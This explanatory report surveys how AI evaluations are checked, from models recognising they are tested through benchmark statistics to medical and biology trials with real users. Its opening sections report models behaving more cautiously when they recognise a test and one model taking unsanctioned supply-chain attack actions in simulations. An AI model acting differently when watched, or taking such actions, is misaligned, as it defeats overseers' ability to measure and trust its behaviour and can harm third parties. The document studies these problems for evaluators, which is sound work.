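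The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to search its written reasoning for remarks about it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs. This method misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Written reasoning has also generally become weaker evidence of why a model acts as it does.

The evaluator can instead ask the model afterwards what the task was for. When asked this, Mythos 5 identified the task as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. This figure may be too high, because the question can prompt the model to consider a possibility that had not affected its behaviour. To check for false alarms, the evaluator can ask the same question after ordinary work. If the model also called, say, 40% of that work a test, the 45% would be weak evidence that it can tell tests from ordinary work.

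Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. For its system card on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant the readings linked recognition of a test to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The method also depends on the judge interpreting the readings correctly.

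A fourth method is to make the test more or less realistic and see whether the behaviour changes. This measures the effect that matters most, but only for the signs of a test that the evaluator thought to change. Adding realistic detail can also make the task harder or the misconduct more tempting, so the evaluator must keep the difficulty and the temptation the same.

Some models notice that they are in a simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others.

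Astra's attacks are worth taking seriously, although one could reasonably dismiss them because Astra was right that nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that Astra still broke the rules of its task, and that models in the real incidents had wrongly called their targets simulated. A model's belief that nothing is real therefore doesn't make its actions safe. But this is not a good reason to expect Astra to attack in 32% of similar real situations.

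### How recognition changes the measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 6% when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, the observed rate is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%.

If a later version recognises 80% of tests, the observed rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

The developer could report that misconduct had fallen by more than half, although the rate outside tests is still 6%.

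This calculation assumes that the model never thinks it is being tested during ordinary use, but a small departure from that assumption would hardly change the result. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. If the invented model mistook ordinary use for a test that often, its rate there would still be about 5.96%.

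It matters more whether the tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests resemble ordinary use. The 6% figure will be too high for ordinary use if those tests offer more temptation to misbehave than ordinary use does, and too low if they offer less.

The calculation also assumes that recognition causes the difference between 1% and 6%. Perhaps half of the scenarios are clumsy, which makes them easy to recognise as tests, and also give the model little reason to misbehave. The evaluator could then see 1% in those scenarios and 6% in the others even if recognition had no effect. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can write two versions of each scenario that differ only in the signs that it is a test, and choose at random which one the model gets.

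Finally, the evaluator has to know which tests the model recognised. If the later version recognises 80% of tests but mentions it in only half of those, an evaluator who discards the runs with such remarks keeps 60% of all runs. The model recognised the test in two thirds of these without saying so. The misconduct rate in the remaining runs is about 2.7%, less than half the true 6%.

In AISI's tests, the newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but recognised the test more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped reduce the attacks, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

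The number of runs that Mythos 5.1 did not recognise as tests can help show whether recognition explains its improvement over Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of its 300 runs. If it recognised 90% of them, 30 unrecognised runs remain, with at most one attack among them. Assuming those 30 runs are independent, the true attack rate in unrecognised runs could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is still far below the 60% for Mythos 5. Recognition alone would then be unlikely to explain the improvement. If Mythos 5.1 recognised 99% of the runs, only three unrecognised runs would remain, and the evaluator could conclude almost nothing from them. Evaluators should therefore report the number of unrecognised runs as well as the total.

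### Safety, realism and full ability

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and can now resume most of its work.

These precautions are necessary, but they can weaken the other two assumptions. Restricting internet access may stop a model from finding a tool that a real attacker would have, so its score may understate its ability. Simulating the internet keeps outsiders safe, but the model may detect the simulation and behave differently. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by stocking a closed network with the tools and documents that the task needs. They can also run some harmless tasks both on the closed network and with monitored internet access, then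 compare the scores to see how much the restriction affects them.

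## Checking the statistical model and what the score measures

Even if the grading in the software test is correct and the model behaved as it would in use, the evaluator still has to turn 2,500 ones and zeros into a score, give it a margin of error, and say what it measures. Each step depends on assumptions about how the answers came about. These assumptions are easy to miss when the score is an average, because averaging looks like plain arithmetic.

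### Why an average is already a model

The usual justification for averaging comes from classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is what a test-taker would average over endless equivalent tests. Classical test theory assumes that the error in each score averages zero over those tests and is unrelated to the true score, so strong test-takers are no luckier than weak ones. If both assumptions hold, a longer test brings the average score closer to the true score.

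A model makes a random error when it happens to try a bad approach on one attempt, but losing five points whenever the answer options have letters instead of numbers is a systematic error, because it happens every time.

Averaging also gives every question the same weight. Item response theory instead allows some questions to reveal more than others. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

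P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a question has b = 0 and a = 2, a model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with θ = −1 has a 12% chance. If a is only 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the question is much less useful for telling which model is stronger.

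Evaluators use the answers of many models to estimate each question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b), then estimate each model's ability. A correct answer counts toward that estimate in proportion to the question's a. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a = 2 and 50 with a = 0.5. One model gets 45 of the first kind and 25 of the second right, and another gets 25 of the first and 45 of the second. Both models score 70%, but the first gets a higher ability estimate.

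These estimates rely on stronger assumptions than an average does. The simplest version treats ability as a single number, but *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* points out that a reading test may draw on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension. Answers must also be independent once ability is known. Two questions about the same passage can break this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may get both wrong. Finally, each question must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every model. If one developer's models struggle with a question only because of how they split words into tokens, the question is harder for them than for equally able rivals.

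### Errors that don't average out

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that AI models break the assumptions about error that both theories share. A model's mistakes depend on how someone phrases the question, on settings such as the one that controls randomness, and on whatever else is in the prompt. These effects are systematic, so Jo and Wilson add them to the equation:

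observed score = true score + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

The phrasing effect would average out if the test used a random sample of the natural ways to ask each question. But each question usually has only one phrasing, and the same people or program wrote all the phrasings. If their style suits a particular model, it helps that model throughout the test.

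Jo and Wilson tested how much phrasing matters by giving seven small open models eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme or spotting a sarcastic statement. They compared each model's score on the original questions with its average over 20 rewordings of each question. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On the original rhyming questions, one Llama model scored below its average, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored above theirs. On a task about judging causes, one smaller Qwen model and one smaller Gemma model each outscored a larger model from the same family on the original questions, but the larger models had higher averages over the rewordings.

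The effect was generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at roughly 0–8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on GPQA. These figures are a reason to measure the effect, but they are a poor guide to its current size because today's models are much stronger. Rewording doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody knows the full range of natural phrasings and evaluators have to assume that the effects of their own rewordings average out to zero.

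### Four theories applied to the same answers

Jo and Wilson analysed the seven models' answers under four theories of capability: classical test theory, item response theory, a cognitive diagnostic model and a Bayesian network skill model. The cognitive diagnostic model represents capability as a set of separate skills, and the evaluator specifies which skills each task needs. The Bayesian network model also lets some skills depend on others.

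The first two theories generally ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated some models that had similar averages, and it needed fewer questions. It also gave one Qwen model a lower estimated ability on the sarcasm task than on a word-category task, even though the model's accuracy was the same on both, because the sarcasm questions were easier.

The two skill theories led to different explanations for why the AI models did badly at recommending films. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only a lack of social reasoning could explain the failures. In the network, a lack of world knowledge could also explain many of them, so the AI models' scores for social reasoning were much higher.

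The claim that a model is weak at social reasoning depends on the researchers' diagram of which tasks need which skills. Adding tasks that need social reasoning but no knowledge of films could help check the diagram. Rerunning the same tasks wouldn't show whether it is right.

### The Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. They ask evaluators to state and justify their choice on an Evaluation Card, one of several reporting cards that researchers have proposed. It has four questions, which an evaluator might answer as follows for the software test:

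| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What should a higher score mean? | The model passes on a larger share of attempts, with every task counting equally |
| Do the tasks have an underlying structure of skills? | Probably. Finding a fault and repairing it are different skills, but the score doesn't separate them |
| Which sources of variation does the score average over, and which are fixed? | It averages over tasks and five attempts. The instructions, tools and time limit are fixed |
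| Do the conclusions hold under other plausible theories? | Item response theory ranks the models in the same order, except for two that are nearly tied |

The third answer is especially useful to other laboratories. If they fix the same conditions differently without knowing it, the result is dark uncertainty.

Jo and Wilson accept engineers' use of benchmarks as tools for improving models quickly, but they argue that this still involves deciding which variation is meaningful and which is noise. Many engineers would consider all this checking unnecessary, because an average is easy to compute and explain, and they can tolerate some vagueness about what it measures as long as higher scores tend to go with better products. Jo and Wilson reply that stating the decision need not slow anyone down, and that it prevents misunderstandings when someone reuses the score for another purpose.

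The engineers' argument is strong when one team compares two versions of a model under identical conditions, because shared errors largely cancel out, but it is weaker when the same scores appear in press releases. Even within a team, engineers need to know how much of a gain could be due to chance, or they may adopt changes that do nothing.

### Answers that are not independent

Evaluators who reword test questions can easily overestimate how much evidence the rewordings add. Suppose a test has 20 questions, each phrased 10 ways, and a model gets 140 of the 200 answers right, or 70%. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 percentage points.

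Answers to the same question tend to agree, however. Suppose their correlation is 0.3. If the model gets one phrasing right, it then has a 79% chance of getting another phrasing of that question right. If it gets the first one wrong, the chance is only 49%. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of answers per question and the correlation between them:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

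Dividing 200 by 3.7 gives 54, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error therefore grows from 6 points to 12.

Adding phrasings barely reduces the margin of error. With 100 phrasings of each of the 20 questions, the evaluator would have 2,000 answers and a margin of 11 points. With 200 different questions, each phrased one way, the margin would be about 6 points. Extra phrasings are still useful for showing whether wording matters, but an evaluator who wants a precise score should write more questions.

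The evaluator can get the right margin without estimating the correlation. They average the ten answers to each question, take the standard deviation of the 20 averages, and divide it by √20 to get the standard error. Jo and Wilson instead use a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the phrasings of each question together, and recalculates the score. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the margin. With only 20 questions, both methods give only a rough margin.

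Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose 500 software tasks come in roughly equal numbers from 12 projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is about 3, so the 500 tasks give about as much information as 165 independent ones. If a model passes 70% of the tasks with one attempt at each, the margin of error is 7 percentage points, instead of the 4 it would be if the tasks were independent.

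### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

The right margin of error depends on whether the claim is about the questions in the test or about a wider set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions like them.

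The estimate can be the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, as in the software test, where it is 70%. But benchmark accuracy on the 500 tasks is uncertain only because the model's results vary between attempts. With five attempts per task, its 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the evaluator could have chosen other tasks, which raises the margin to about 3.2 points. With a single attempt per task, the margin for generalized accuracy would be 4 points, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 2.9.

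A developer checking whether an update broke anything on these 500 tasks needs benchmark accuracy, but the manager deciding whether to use the model on new bugs needs at least generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model may be better on these questions even if there isn't good evidence that it would be better on others.

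The wider margin is still calculated as if the tasks were a random sample, so it doesn't cover kinds of bug that the evaluator left out, such as those that are hard to check.

Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and treat question difficulty as random variation around an average. This method produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy, with narrower margins of error, on data from 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. The narrower margins depend on additional assumptions about the data, although the method provides some ways to check them.

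Separating variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question can show how to make a score more precise. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging logical arguments. Results on the table task varied more between questions but less when a model repeated the same question. Adding questions would therefore do more to make the table score precise, while repeated attempts would be more useful for the logic score.

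The analysis also called into question the assumption that question writers' difficulty labels apply to models. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a model's success on questions labelled "expert" is weak evidence that it can answer questions that are hard for models.

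### Whether the score measures the construct

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, as with the program that passed a medical test by always picking the longest option. Two kinds of evidence can expose such problems. Convergent evidence is agreement between a test and other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with measures of different constructs. Psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined them in 1959 in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods.

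*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies this to reasoning and knowledge. Suppose scores on a multiple-choice reasoning test correlate at 0.5 with scores on an open-ended reasoning test and at 0.8 with scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The correlation is higher between the two tests that share a format than between the two that test reasoning, so the format probably affects the scores more than reasoning does.

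*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then compared how they ranked the models. It excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems.

Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as strongly as they agreed with other reasoning benchmarks, and the same was true of knowledge benchmarks. This makes it hard to use them to support a claim that one model reasons better while another knows more. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly with each other, as did refusal benchmarks, and some rankings were nearly unrelated or even opposed. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a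 shared concept did.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues note that safety concepts may have several parts that don't correlate. If so, two good tests of different parts could disagree, and the label "bias" would be too broad for either score. Some benchmarks did behave as intended. Scores on tests of refusing harmful requests had a strong negative correlation with scores on tests of not refusing harmless ones, as one would expect if cautious models refuse more of everything.

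### What the BBQ bias test measures

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests for social bias in question answering. It presents each multiple-choice question twice, once with too little context to answer it and once with enough, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the answer isn't there.

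Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy on 100 unanswerable questions. One chooses the stereotyped answer in all 20 of its errors, while the other chooses it in 10 and the opposite answer in 10. Only the first model's errors show a bias. BBQ also has a bias score, which would separate the two models, but according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

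Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Scores on a second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks. In this test, a model predicts whether people earn over $50,000 from details such as age, race and education, and is marked down for differences between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore score worse.

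*BenchMIRT*, a method released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, supports the finding about BBQ. It uses a form of item response theory that covers several abilities and estimates how much each question depends on each one. Ai2 applied it to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without using information about each benchmark's purpose. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interpreted as safety and general reasoning. BBQ was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety, so a low score may partly mean that a model had trouble understanding the questions.

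The same analysis found that models with stronger reasoning tended to get worse safety scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Ai2 counts a model's failure to provide that knowledge as the safe result, so a weak model could look safe because it doesn't know the answers. If its developer made it more capable, its score could fall even if its willingness to help with harm hadn't changed.

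The two dimensions may partly reflect Ai2's choice of benchmarks, since six were for reasoning and ten came from one safety suite. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks for AISI and estimated abilities that fell into three groups, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. Their method assumes that each question depends on at most one ability, and they warn that the groups could be distorted if this is false. Ai2 describes a BBQ question that seems to need two, because the model has to keep track of a grandfather and a grandson and also avoid a stereotype about age.

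Correlations alone can't show what BBQ measures. The developers with the best reasoning models may also do the most to reduce bias, which would produce the same pattern. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for a general ability that raises scores on many benchmarks. The wording of the questions makes their explanation plausible, but an experiment would be more convincing.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing unwanted skills separately. An evaluator could do that here by replacing John with a second woman, Anna. If a model still names one of the two, it has missed that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a stereotype about men can't explain the error. If a model makes this mistake on 15% of the altered questions and 16% of the originals, most of its errors on BBQ are probably failures of reading or reasoning. If it makes the mistake on only 2% of the altered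 questions, bias is a much better explanation for the 16%.

A high BBQ score is also weak evidence about bias in other kinds of output. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) found no positive relationship, in English or Korean, between BBQ scores and scores on a test in which models write continuations of similar ambiguous passages. BBQ scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tried 22 prompt combinations on a small Qwen model, and the model's score for age bias on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.139 to 0.326, where zero is the fairest result.

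BBQ accuracy can support the claim that a model usually recognises when a short passage doesn't answer a question about people from different groups. The broader claim that the model is not biased needs evidence from other tests as well.

### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks shows that benchmark papers rarely contain the evidence needed to catch problems like these. The researchers started with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model, and 29 experts chose and reviewed the final 445.

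| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Treated it as having several parts | 61.2% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

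Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness, so the definition may not settle what the term means. The 35.2% of papers that compared benchmarks is an upper limit on the share that provided convergent evidence, because comparing two benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean checking whether they rank models alike.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But reviewer error is unlikely to explain the finding that about five papers in six reported no measure of uncertainty when comparing results.

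Checking a new benchmark against existing ones has since become easier because Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores. The maker of a new bias test can run it on some of the same 53 models and see which benchmarks rank them similarly. If the closest matches are mainly reasoning benchmarks, the maker can look for the cause before anyone uses the score to call a model fair.

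## Checking whether the result holds in use

A score can be correct, fair and precise but still poorly predict what happens when people use the system. Evaluators can easily miss this because the outcome depends on people who took no part in the test.

Medicine has some of the best-documented examples. Language models pass medical licensing exams, and some health services and companies hope to offer them to the public as a first source of advice. This plan assumes that people who consult a model will understand their symptoms better and choose more suitable care.

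### Models alone and models with people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

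Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly and asked them the same questions.

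| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Roughly 47% | Not significantly different from people using a model |

The 47% is estimated from the odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times higher for people without a model. Using a model made people worse at identifying conditions and did not improve their choice of care. The models' own result on care should already have worried a health service, because people who followed every recommendation would still have been wrong 44% of the time.

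Much of the trouble began before participants made any decision. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with a message that left out necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors learn to ask for what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

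The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

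Tests without real users would not have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about conditions for which people using those models scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

The trial's participants read about symptoms and weren't ill themselves. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms better, or might panic. The trial also used models from 2024, and today's are much stronger. It is still good evidence against assuming that a model's score carries over to its users, but weak evidence about how well people would do with a current model.

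Other users may also do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students presumably know which details matter and can judge the model's suggestions.

### Splitting the 61-point gap

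Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each hidden assumption contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%. They changed one condition at a time:

1. The model gets the doctors' full scenario in a single prompt and scores 95%.
2. It gets a single message written by a participant instead, and the score falls to 83%. They attribute these 12 points to who writes the query.
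3. The participant and the model have a conversation, and the score falls to 64%. They attribute these 19 points to the type of interaction.
4. The score now depends on the participant's final answer, and it falls to 34%. They attribute these 30 points to the participant's decision.

The first two changes concern what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which hold that the prompts and responses in the test resemble those in use. An evaluator can check these by collecting conversations. The last change concerns an outcome assumption, which holds that what the test scores matches what people care about. Checking it requires data on what people do after the conversation. Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half of this gap, and that closing the rest requires studying people's behaviour.

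This distinction helps an evaluator decide what data to collect, but it isn't clear-cut. A patient's second message depends on how the model answered the first. An evaluator therefore can't test a new model by replaying a conversation recorded with an old one, because the patient might have responded differently to the new model. Testing even a task assumption may require new participants whenever the model changes.

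### How far to trust the split

The size of each share depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the evaluator had introduced conversation first, while a doctor still wrote the messages, and the score had fallen from 95% to 70%. Letting patients write the messages would then have lowered it to 64%. Conversation would account for 25 points of the drop instead of 19, and the change of writer for 6 instead of 12. The 70% is invented, but the actual figure could well differ from the one the published split suggests.

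Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the split as a rough guide to which assumptions to test. They add that the task assumptions together account for 31 points in either order, but this is true only if the evaluator changes both before adding the participant's decision. To measure the decision first, a researcher could show people the model's answer to the doctors' full scenario and ask what they would do. If 90% then named a relevant condition, the decision alone would account for 5 points, and most of the loss would come from the conversation or its interaction with the decision. None of the trial's four groups was tested this way.

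The last 30 points are also a remainder, so they include every difference between the last two measurements, including any that nobody has identified. The scoring rule is probably one such difference, because an answer needed only one correct condition to pass, which favored longer lists. If each condition had an independent 34% chance of being correct, a list of two would pass 56% of the time, compared with 34% for a list of one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.3. Some of the 30 points may therefore reflect participants' shorter lists rather than a refusal to believe the model.

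The middle figure, 64%, is also uncertain. By the trial's own count, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations. Using 69% would attribute five percentage points to the participant's decision instead of the conversation.

Finally, the evaluator has to compare people who have a system with people who don't to find out whether it helps, because a gap between test and use doesn't show this. The group without a model was significantly better at naming conditions, although Raman and colleagues write in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, an article about their paper, that access to a model had no significant effect on patients' understanding. If a health service closed a fifth of the 61-point gap, its users would go from 34% to about 46%, which is still no better than the control group's estimated 47%.

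### The BenchmarkCard

Raman and colleagues want the makers of each benchmark to publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that states the benchmark's assumptions. Anyone planning to use a model then checks each answer against their own setting. This is a condensed version of their card for the test of models alone:

| Question | Type | Benchmark | Does it hold when patients use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
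| What is the intended use? | – | Measuring how well models identify conditions and the right care | Patients use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who created the examples? | Task | Seven experienced physicians | No. Patients write their own queries |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly. Patients may omit or misreport things |
| Is there one prompt or a conversation? | Task | One prompt | No. Patients have a conversation |
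| Does the model make the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. The patient does |
| What outcome does the benchmark measure? | Outcome | How often the model is correct | No. The real outcome also depends on what patients do with the advice |

The card would have given a health service good reason to doubt that the 95% applied to its patients. It would not have shown which of the four "no" answers mattered most, and none of its fixed questions covers the scoring rule. Raman and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether such cards improve decisions.

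Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that practitioners already know all this by arguing that people with very different backgrounds now use the same model for different purposes, so they can't be expected to share the same unstated knowledge. A practitioner may also know that patients write differently from doctors without knowing whether this affects the model's performance more than having a conversation does.

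### Testing in stages

The card is the starting point for what Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation:

1. Compare the card with the planned use and note the differences.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as messages from real users.
3. Measure how far the score drops under those conditions. If the drop is large, improve the model, perhaps with more targeted data, before going on.
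4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they could matter and how much evidence already exists.
5. Test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomized trials.

This puts the checks that take the least effort first. Suppose an evaluator collects 50 messages from patients, and the model names a relevant condition for 42 of them, or 84%. The 95% margin of error is about ten points either way. This sample is large enough to show that the model scores below 95%, but not to measure precisely how far below.

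Raman and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that practitioners can safely deploy a model once the remaining drop in performance is small enough. If four assumptions each lower performance by an acceptable five points, together they could lower it by 20. A model can also be bad without any drop, for example if it chooses the right care only 56% of the time both on the test and in use.

### Two other medical cases

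Raman and colleagues support their argument with two more studies. The first, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), used hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. Three models based on Llama 2 averaged 59–68% accuracy when they received all the necessary information at once. When they had to request examinations and test results themselves, their accuracy fell by 11–13 points.

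Those models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Raman and colleagues' card for this study describes the deployment as clinicians working with a model, but the study was a simulation with old records, and no clinician used a model in it. It therefore tests a task assumption and provides no evidence about what doctors do with a model's advice.

The second study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), tests a proxy. In it, 21 health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, got feedback from a language model, and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, and afterwards rated the first and final plans without knowing which was which.

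The health workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for three common conditions showed no significant increase in detected cases. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so their review did little to filter the advice.

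An evaluator who had relied only on the health workers' opinions, or even on the academic reviews, would have reported a success. The physicians' ratings are better evidence, but still a proxy for patients' health. For ethical reasons, nobody used the model's advice in treatment, so the study can't show whether that advice would have helped or harmed anyone.

### From biology scores to help in the laboratory

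Safety claims often rely on a similar inference from a model's knowledge to what a person could do with it. Models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has raised concern that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that mimic the stages of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

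Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of those without), though chance could explain the difference. They also reached more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

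They offer two explanations for why the models helped less than the written tests had indicated. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Second, some skills are hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. However, heavier users didn't do significantly better, so more use alone might not have helped.

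The trial gives good reason not to treat a high score on a biology test as a measure of how much a model helps novices. But it doesn't show that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core tasks is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate to a quarter to their multiplying it by 2.6.

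Using the trial to argue that current models are safe would be an even bigger mistake. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. People with more practice or better tools might get more help from a model. But the tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the laboratory was already equipped, so completing them would not show that a person could carry out a whole project.

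### When a trial is worth its cost

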